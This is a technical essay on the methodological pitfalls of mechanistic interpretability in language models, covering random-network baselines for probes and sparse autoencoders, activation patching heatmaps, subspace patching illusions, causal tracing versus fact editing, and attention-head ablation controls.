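The untrained network here is a computational null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the idea further by randomising all the weights of BERT, a language model from 2018. It then averages the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Several of the main axes of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

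A network with random weights has learned nothing about films, but it still gives a word the same vector every time. The average of the vectors in a sentence is therefore a scrambled record of which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" are strong evidence of its sentiment. This is probably why the probe succeeds.

The proposed remedy is a significance test that replaces guessing with random networks as the standard to beat. The researcher re-randomises the network B times, trains a new probe on each copy, and computes

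p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing with large effect sizes, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the random networks did as well as the real one at each layer. The gap between BERT and the random networks did widen in later layers, and failing this test doesn't prove that BERT's layers contribute nothing. For part of speech, the middle layers still beat the random networks, though with much smaller effect sizes than against guessing the most common tag, and the other layers did not. The paper cautions against concluding that those other layers lack part-of-speech information,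 since a linear probe can already get much of it from the embeddings.

Which null to use depends on the claim. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings tests what the layers add, and comparing against a partly trained checkpoint tests what the rest of training added. The paper also lists randomly rotating the activations, which is a sensible check on a claim about individual neurons but useless against an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn the rotated directions. Several of these nulls need at most one run of the network, so compute is a weak reason to omit them. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a very low bar.

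### Maps of the world

The best-known probe figure of recent years is probably the map in Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They trained linear probes to predict a place's location from the activations of Llama-2 models. They concluded that language models learn linear representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model", but said this needed further investigation.

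*There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post, replicated the figure using the same dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It dropped the roughly 7,000 of 40,000 landmarks whose country the model got wrong, and found what its author calls a pretty good linear representation of a globe. One commenter suspected that very simple models would give a similar result, because the names of nearby places are statistically associated. The replication doesn't test this objection, since the same map would appear if the commenter were right.

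*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests the objection with static word vectors. These give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in text, and no network processes the sentence. The study averaged the vectors for the words in each place name, then looked for the other words most similar to the names of places further north, south, east or west. The words that tracked longitude were the easiest to interpret. Removing the directions spanned by country names from the vectors reduced the probe's performance more than removing those spanned by matched random words.

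At least part of the map from static vectors therefore seems to come from associations with countries. Country information alone can make the map look impressive, because it is enough for a probe to put most dots in roughly the right part of the world. Plotting towns within a single country would be a harder test of the probe.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reran the first of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on a small model, Pythia-160m, and compared the results with a null that had random layers. A probe on the null's last layer still explained about 38% of the variation in the coordinates (R² of about 0.38). The trained layers slightly improved on the geometry they received from the embeddings, and by the final layers they scored about 25 standard deviations above the null. At the embedding layer, the probe scored about 100 standard deviations above guessing. These two figures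 come from different layers and baselines, so the drop from 100 to 25 does not measure how much the correction removed.

This evidence supports a weaker form of the original claim. The trained layers add spatial structure, but much of the map is already present in the embeddings of the names. The embeddings are part of the model and are also learned in training, so it is fair to say that the model represents space, but the map alone isn't evidence that the layers compute it. The Llama-2 models are far larger than Pythia-160m, and their layers may add much more.

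### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting the property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words.

They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without edits, BERT's final layer gave the right word 94% of the time.

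| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named-entity type | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
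| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

Phrase boundaries are an example of decodable but unused information. A probe could decode them with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, yet BERT predicted words marginally better without them. Part of speech is not an example, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions, with either set of tags.

The dependency result is much weaker than it looks. Word accuracy fell by 87 points, but the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. In a second version of the experiment, which hid the word to be predicted from BERT, both removals gave an accuracy of 4.67%. By Elazar and colleagues' own criterion, that result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency information.

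The second version is also a better test of prediction because it hides the word BERT has to predict. In the first version, BERT can see that word, so the task is closer to copying. The part-of-speech result held when the word was hidden. Removing the 12-tag information lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. The loss was mainly on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%. The phrase-boundary result was slightly less clear, because removing phrase-end information now lowered accuracy about one point more than the control did.

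The layers where a probe predicts a property most accurately may not be the layers where that property matters. When the word was hidden, probes could predict the 12 part-of-speech tags accurately only towards the last layers, but removing the tag information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. A researcher who assumed that BERT handles part of speech where probe accuracy peaks would have missed the effect around layer 3.

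Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (a rank correlation of about 0.09), but six properties make this a very weak test, and the individual cases are better evidence. They also stress that their method removes only what a linear probe can find, along with anything correlated with it. Later layers could sometimes recover a property after its removal. "Unused" here means that the final prediction didn't depend on the linearly readable version at that layer.

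### Feature scores on random transformers

Papers that label the features of a sparse autoencoder often support the labels with an auto-interpretability score. To compute the score, one language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which pieces of text activate the feature. The score is higher when more of the predictions are correct.

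Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. For one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third was the model before training. They trained separate SAEs on each version and scored 100 features per SAE.

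On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. On smaller models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, the randomised versions scored lower. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar between trained and randomised versions. Another common measure is how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It is uninformative here because a random model has no predictive performance to preserve.

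Heap and colleagues also tested a version that kept the trained weights but replaced each incoming word vector with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time. The auto-interpretability score fell to near chance. In the large model, it had hardly changed when the weights were untrained but each word kept a consistent vector. The score therefore appears to depend mostly on whether features line up with recognisable words, which is a property of the input.

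### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model alone. They began with artificial data, where the right answer is known. They generated vectors of 100 numbers, each of them a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 features to find those directions. The standard measure of success is

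explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three found almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. Explained variance therefore did not indicate which type had recovered the true directions.

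Real activations come without a known answer, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately crippled ones. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which features are active for a given input, and the decoder holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
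- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move a little. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
- *Frozen encoder*: random weights fix what each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

They scored the baseline and trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction: auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. *Sparse probing* picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well a probe on that feature alone does. *Causal editing* copies selected feature values from another entity to try to change one fact about an entity (Paris is now in Japan) while leaving others alone (people there still speak French). The baseline's headline scores were 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for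 sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE.

The full results for one type of SAE on the 12th layer of Gemma-2-2B show that these pairs don't all come from the same baseline.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
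| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on sparse probing but does badly on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The scales also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5. Compared with that, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is poor. The near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues found on causal editing at a later Gemma layer and in Llama-3-8B aren't informative either, because the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

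The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A feature direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a given random one, so each feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction that is useful in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature reaching a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a partial match could be enough for these tests. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, sparse probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. These drops are smaller than one would expect if partial matches explained most of the scores, which partly answers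 the concern.

Which half is frozen matters a great deal for interpretability, because the score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so it isn't very surprising that their features make sense to a reader. The frozen encoder is the stricter test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Some of those still had coherent labels, so a handful of well-chosen examples is weak evidence.

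The first rival explanation listed for probes likely also accounts for the good scores on the other two tests. Sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 features, and with that many, some will track almost any topic by chance. Causal editing trains a mask to select which feature values to copy, and the mask, like a probe with 1,000 hidden units, may be able to learn much of the task itself.

Averaged over three training runs, trained SAEs significantly beat the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. But an interpretability score of 0.90 or a probing score of 0.72 still means little without a baseline SAE's score on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict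 on SAEs themselves.

### What a random network preserves

A defender of these methods can reply that a random network is a poor analogue of the dead salmon, because a random transformer responds to text in an orderly way, while a dead fish doesn't respond to photographs at all. Language is sparse, in that any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve this sparsity and may even amplify it, though they leave the cause open. On this view, an SAE that finds a "measurement words" feature in a random network has correctly described something real. The mistake is to present the same kind of feature in a trained network as something the network learned to compute.

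This reply is right about the features, and it makes the null more useful. A score that a random network can match is evidence about the text and the architecture. To support a claim about learned computation, a researcher needs a measure that differs between trained and random networks. Earlier work that Heap and colleagues cite found that auto-interpretability did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Chess may differ because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't a sparse pattern in the input the way a rare word is.

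For language models, their own candidate is the entropy of a feature's activations over different words, which is low if the feature responds to one word and high if it responds to many. This entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise, so even features in late layers stayed close to single words. High entropy is not enough by itself, because the version with noise in place of word vectors had the highest entropy and features that nobody could describe. A late-layer feature that responds to many different words and still has an accurate description is much harder to attribute to the embeddings. Only an intervention can test whether the model uses such a feature.

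## Patching heatmaps: what the intervention can and cannot locate

In a patching heatmap, a bright square means that copying the activation of one component or layer at one word position changed the output. Bright squares sometimes mark where the model does the computation, but the pattern also depends on choices the researcher made beforehand, and a patch can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

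### How a heatmap is made

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" back to "Paris".

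Repeating the third run for every site fills in the heatmap. A site may be an attention head, an MLP layer (which processes each word position separately), or a point in the residual stream (the running total to which every head and MLP layer adds its output).

The map can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the computation it can locate. It misses any component that behaves the same way on both, even if the answer depends heavily on that component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several corrupted prompts to pair with the Colosseum prompt. Using "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian version traces where it represents the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces how it selects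 which fact to recall.

Causal tracing, a version of patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual knowledge, corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the word embeddings instead of swapping words. Zhang and Nanda compared both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP layers at the last word of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped words the peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together. A second team could keep reproducing the layer-16 peak as long as it also used noise.

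Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in training, and they offer tentative evidence from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In this task, "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to into the answer. On clean prompts, they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping a name kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names, while noise left the heads' attention divided between them (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers recovered all of the behaviour after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however, since swapping gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

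Even with the method fixed, the result depends on which words are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the technique found all three when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead.

The next choice is the metric. A model computes a score called a *logit* for each possible next word and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers usually measure either the probability of the right answer or the *logit difference*, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects at the last word-piece of each subject and divided the total by the total for the middle word-pieces.

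| Corruption | Ratio, using probability | Ratio, using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The top left cell appears to strongly support the claim that models recall a fact at the last word of its subject. In the bottom right cell, patching the middle of the subject has a larger effect than patching the last word.

Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One head known to oppose the right answer scored −0.022, which didn't reach their detection cutoff of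 about −0.027, though they detected it when they used the logit difference.

Many maps of factual recall patch a window of neighbouring layers at once and plot the joint effect at the window's centre. If each layer contributed independently, the joint effect would equal the sum of the single-layer effects. With the original settings, which corrupt the input with noise and measure the effect in probability, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a wide patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the experiment measured the effect of the whole window, so a bright square doesn't show how much the central layer contributed.

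### Why the two directions give different maps

All these maps are made by copying clean activations into a corrupted run (*restoring*). Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (*corrupting*) can give a very different map of the same network.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why with three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and C combines them with a logic gate.

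| Patch | C = A and B | C = A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | C stays at 0 | C rises to 1 |
| Corrupt A alone | C falls to 0 | C stays at 1 |

B behaves exactly like A, and patching C changes the output in every case. With the AND gate, a restoring map therefore shows only C, while a corrupting map shows all three components. With the OR gate it is the other way round.

Both gates have counterparts in real models. A head that needs the output of an earlier head as well as its own input acts like an AND gate. Backup heads that take over when another fails act like an OR gate.

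*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation of a blank result, which is that if copying the activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND gate is a counterexample. A holds exactly the relevant information, but restoring A doesn't change the output because B is still corrupted.

Bright squares in a restoring map also need careful reading, because a bright component may depend on others that the map leaves blank. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back the whole behaviour, because the saved activation comes from a run in which every earlier step worked. The map would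 show the neuron but not the head, although the model needs both. Corrupting components instead would identify the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

A restoring map thus tends to show a cross-section of the circuit, a set of sites through which all the relevant information passes. This is useful, but it doesn't show how the sites connect. To find that out, researchers can use *path patching*, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

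### A patch that opens an unused path

So far each patch has replaced a component's entire activation. Researchers also patch a single direction in activation space and leave everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The heatmap then has to locate the right direction as well as the right site. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

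If **v** is a direction of length 1, the patch computes

patched activation = original + (*p*_source − *p*_original) × **v**

where each *p* is the position of an activation along **v**.

Suppose a component's activation has only two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is −1 or 1 depending on the feature of interest, but nothing later in the network uses it. Coordinate 2 affects the output but is 0 on all real data. The activation is (−1, 0) in the original run and (1, 0) in the source run.

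The next patch is along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The original's position along **v** is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, so they differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2**v** = (1, 1) to the original (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). Coordinate 2 is now 1, which never happens on real data, and the output changes.

Patching coordinate 1 alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the output does not depend on that coordinate. Patching coordinate 2 alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching both coordinates in full also gives (1, 0), so it has no effect either. Only patching along the diagonal works, because it uses the difference in coordinate 1 to change coordinate 2, which can affect the output but is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call coordinate 1 *causally disconnected* and coordinate 2 *dormant*.

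A real MLP layer has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space, or three-quarters of it, are lost in the compression and can't affect anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, again with the indirect object task. To pick the right name, the model must track whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as if the two names had swapped places. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which mattered little for the task in earlier circuit work, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The score is the percentage by which a patch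 reduces the right name's lead in logits.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream results are what we would expect from a direction that the model uses. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later computation cannot read. Patching the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

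Two further experiments support their interpretation. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the MLP patch scored 62%, and separating out the disconnected parts reduced this to 17%. They also gave the MLP layer random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the right name's lead even more than the original direction had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding a working direction in layer 8 is weak evidence of what that layer has learned.

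The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

### The reply: same numbers, different conclusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the activations from real inputs usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can easily include a disconnected part. They consider finding such a part a discovery about the network's geometry.

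Their main technical objection uses a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had introduced. It receives a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x again. The third value carries the signal. Yet the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part by the definition above, because certain combined changes to the second and third values cancel out. With x = 1 and a source value of 5, patching the third value raises the output from 1 to 5. With the disconnected part removed first, patching raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test apparently rejects the direction that carries the signal.

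After the disconnected part is removed, what remains of the direction is shorter than 1, and the 20% figure comes from leaving it at that length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they say makes the problem worse. In the toy example, however, the rescaled patch moves the output all the way to 5. Patching along the network's illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also moves the output to 5 with rescaling, and without it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction. Removing the disconnected part therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. For GPT-2, this makes the whole-layer patch and the random-weight experiment better evidence than the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

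The second objection concerns the metric. The MLP patch reduced the right name's lead by almost half but put the wrong name ahead in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues think this means the patch found nothing, because their own work with DAS routinely gives much higher accuracies. They also point out that a model whose confidence falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its lead without changing its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component shouldn't be expected to flip the answer, because four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers. Three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.

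The third objection, about facts, seems right. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so patching along it only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions would do this but few would work on new facts.

Wu and colleagues also reran the name experiment and got an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. The two teams still disagree about what the MLP result means.

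Researchers still dispute whether a direction that works only when patched is evidence about the model's ordinary computation. Makelov and colleagues concede that their evidence could also mean that MLP layer 8 contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely to be common, because they argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain a direction that works only when patched, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They also acknowledge that calling a direction "illusory" assumes a choice of units, since in rotated coordinates the toy network's illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal.

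The papers disagree less than their titles suggest on the narrower question of whether GPT-2 normally uses MLP layer 8 to track the order of the names. Wu and colleagues conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any of this information. Someone who saw only the trained direction's 46.7% could easily have concluded the opposite.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often check where a model stores a fact by editing that part of the model. If a heatmap suggests that layer 6 stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changing layer 6 makes the model say Rome, the edit seems to confirm the heatmap. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

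The experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, causal tracing scored each layer by how much of the right answer's probability returned when the MLP activations there were restored. ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix, then inserted a false answer at each of several layers. The success score was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

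If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the tracing score and editing success should rise together. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, the tracing score 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% may reflect worse results at the last layer. But high success across layers is also evidence against using edits to confirm a location, because if an edit works at almost any layer, success at layer 6 can't show that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues also report that the result held for other editing methods, metrics, models and datasets.

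A natural reply is that editing and tracing test different things. Tracing is used to find where information about the right answer appears during a run, while an edit only has to override that answer somewhere before the output. Hase and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by designing editing tasks closer to tracing. In the closest task, the input was noisy and the edit had to restore the true answer. Success was then related to the tracing score, but the choice of layer predicted success much better. They still regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study how models store facts, but not as a guide to where to edit.

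Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why edits work so widely. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that the intervention stopped working when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a dormant path. That is acceptable for an edit, which is meant to change the model, but it means that an edit's success is not good evidence of where the fact was stored.

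*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that the relationship between tracing scores and editing success varies between models. It studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient-based method and knocking out MLP layers all located factual recall in the same place. Across layers, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where editing kept working in later layers after the tracing score had dropped. Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer instead of comparing layers, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict their result. The agreement between the three methods is decent evidence about where recall happens, and the study rightly chose its editing layers by testing edits directly.

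*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each of those heads. Wang and Veitch first applied the same method to 16 random heads, a control that many papers would have considered sufficient. The selected heads did far better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

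But the recipe computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes used to select the heads, which favours those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, the selected heads matched fine-tuning the whole model, but the random sets were often just as good. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five matched full fine-tuning on their own, and none of them had high probe accuracy. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some weaker sense.

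A trained edit is powerful enough that it may produce much of the effect itself, as the large probes did when they learned random tags. That would explain why edits at random heads succeed and why success at the selected heads was such weak evidence.

### Controls for a patching claim

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three assumptions behind the usual reading of a patching result: the components studied account for every causal path, the patch does not activate a dormant path, and the metric reflects the property in question. They want papers to state these assumptions and test at least one. The cases above suggest which experiments could test them.

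**Patching in both directions** requires one more sweep, and it detects sites in both the AND gate and the OR gate. A site that is blank in both heatmaps is more likely to be irrelevant, although a combination of the two gates could still mask its effect.

Patching the whole space around a direction would have cast doubt on the MLP result in GPT-2, where the effect fell from 46.7% to −8%. Subspaces that cancel each other out would produce the same drop, so the drop shows that the direction needs further evidence but doesn't establish what the direction is. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely because no signal from an earlier layer can bypass the stream at that position.

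**Random directions of equal size** test whether any disturbance that large would have changed the output, but they are a weak control. A random direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so it barely affects the feature being tested. The trained residual-stream direction had a similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. When training produced the direction or edit, the control needs the same training at a random site or in a layer with random weights. Wang and Veitch's first control lacked this training and led to the wrong conclusion.

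**Held-out prompts** show whether a location is specific to a fact or to one way of phrasing it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing models, traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. A handful of examples can't show how common this is, but they are a good reason not to name a layer based on one prompt. Held-out prompts also catch overfitting, which Makelov and colleagues observed when they trained directions on only two names. They don't catch the illusion itself, since the MLP direction reached its 46.7% on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not used in training.

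**Several metrics** take little extra compute, since the model has already run. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead when restoring. The corrupted model usually strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model will lower that answer's logit and raise the score. Plotting the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose or only the wrong answer's fell.

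## Ablation curves and circuit scores: matched controls and backup pathways

Ablating a component can cause a large drop in performance even if the component doesn't perform the task, and can cause no drop even if the network uses it. Papers often take these results as evidence of the opposite. Circuit scores have the same problems, because researchers usually compute them by ablating everything outside the circuit.

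### What a drop can mean

Suppose setting an attention head's output to zero makes a model much worse at copying. The head may do the copying, or it may do something every task needs, such as tracking word order, in which case removing it damages other tasks too.

Zeroing a head can also do damage beyond removing the information it carries. Heads hardly ever output exactly zero normally, so later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training. A head's output may also have a constant part that later layers rely on. For example, if a head outputs either 4 or 6 and a later neuron subtracts 5, the neuron normally works with −1 or 1. Setting the head to 0 removes the information but also leaves the neuron with −5, far outside its usual range. Setting the head to its average, 5, removes the information while keeping the neuron within that range.

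Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task by replacing activations with their averages (*mean ablation*), because zeroing them had given noisy results. An average keeps whatever the averaged inputs have in common. Every sentence in this task repeats one of its names, so an average over such sentences would still indicate that a name is repeated, which is information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

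Researchers need matched controls to rule out general damage to the model, whichever replacement value they use. These controls include removing other components in the same way and testing the ablated model on other tasks.

### An audit of single-head ablation

Huang (2026) ran both controls on GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* after finding a more basic problem in some existing code.

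Each of the 12 heads in one of GPT-2 small's attention layers outputs 64 numbers per word. The layer puts all 768 numbers side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the *output projection*, which mixes the heads together. The correct way to remove the third head is to zero the third block of 64 numbers before the projection. After the projection, each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing the third block there removes a little of every head's contribution.

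Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads both ways. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Huang then reran the whole analysis and got identical result files, apart from the timestamps. The rerun therefore also reproduced the wrong ranking of heads from the faulty version.

The audit used two tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four random words and then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. GPT-2 small got this right 99.5% of the time. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it never succeeded. Accuracy is a poor measure for both tasks, because on arithmetic it can't fall any lower, and on copying it misses any loss of confidence that leaves the right word ranked first. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged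 −0.83 for copying (a typical probability of about 44%) and −7.44 for arithmetic.

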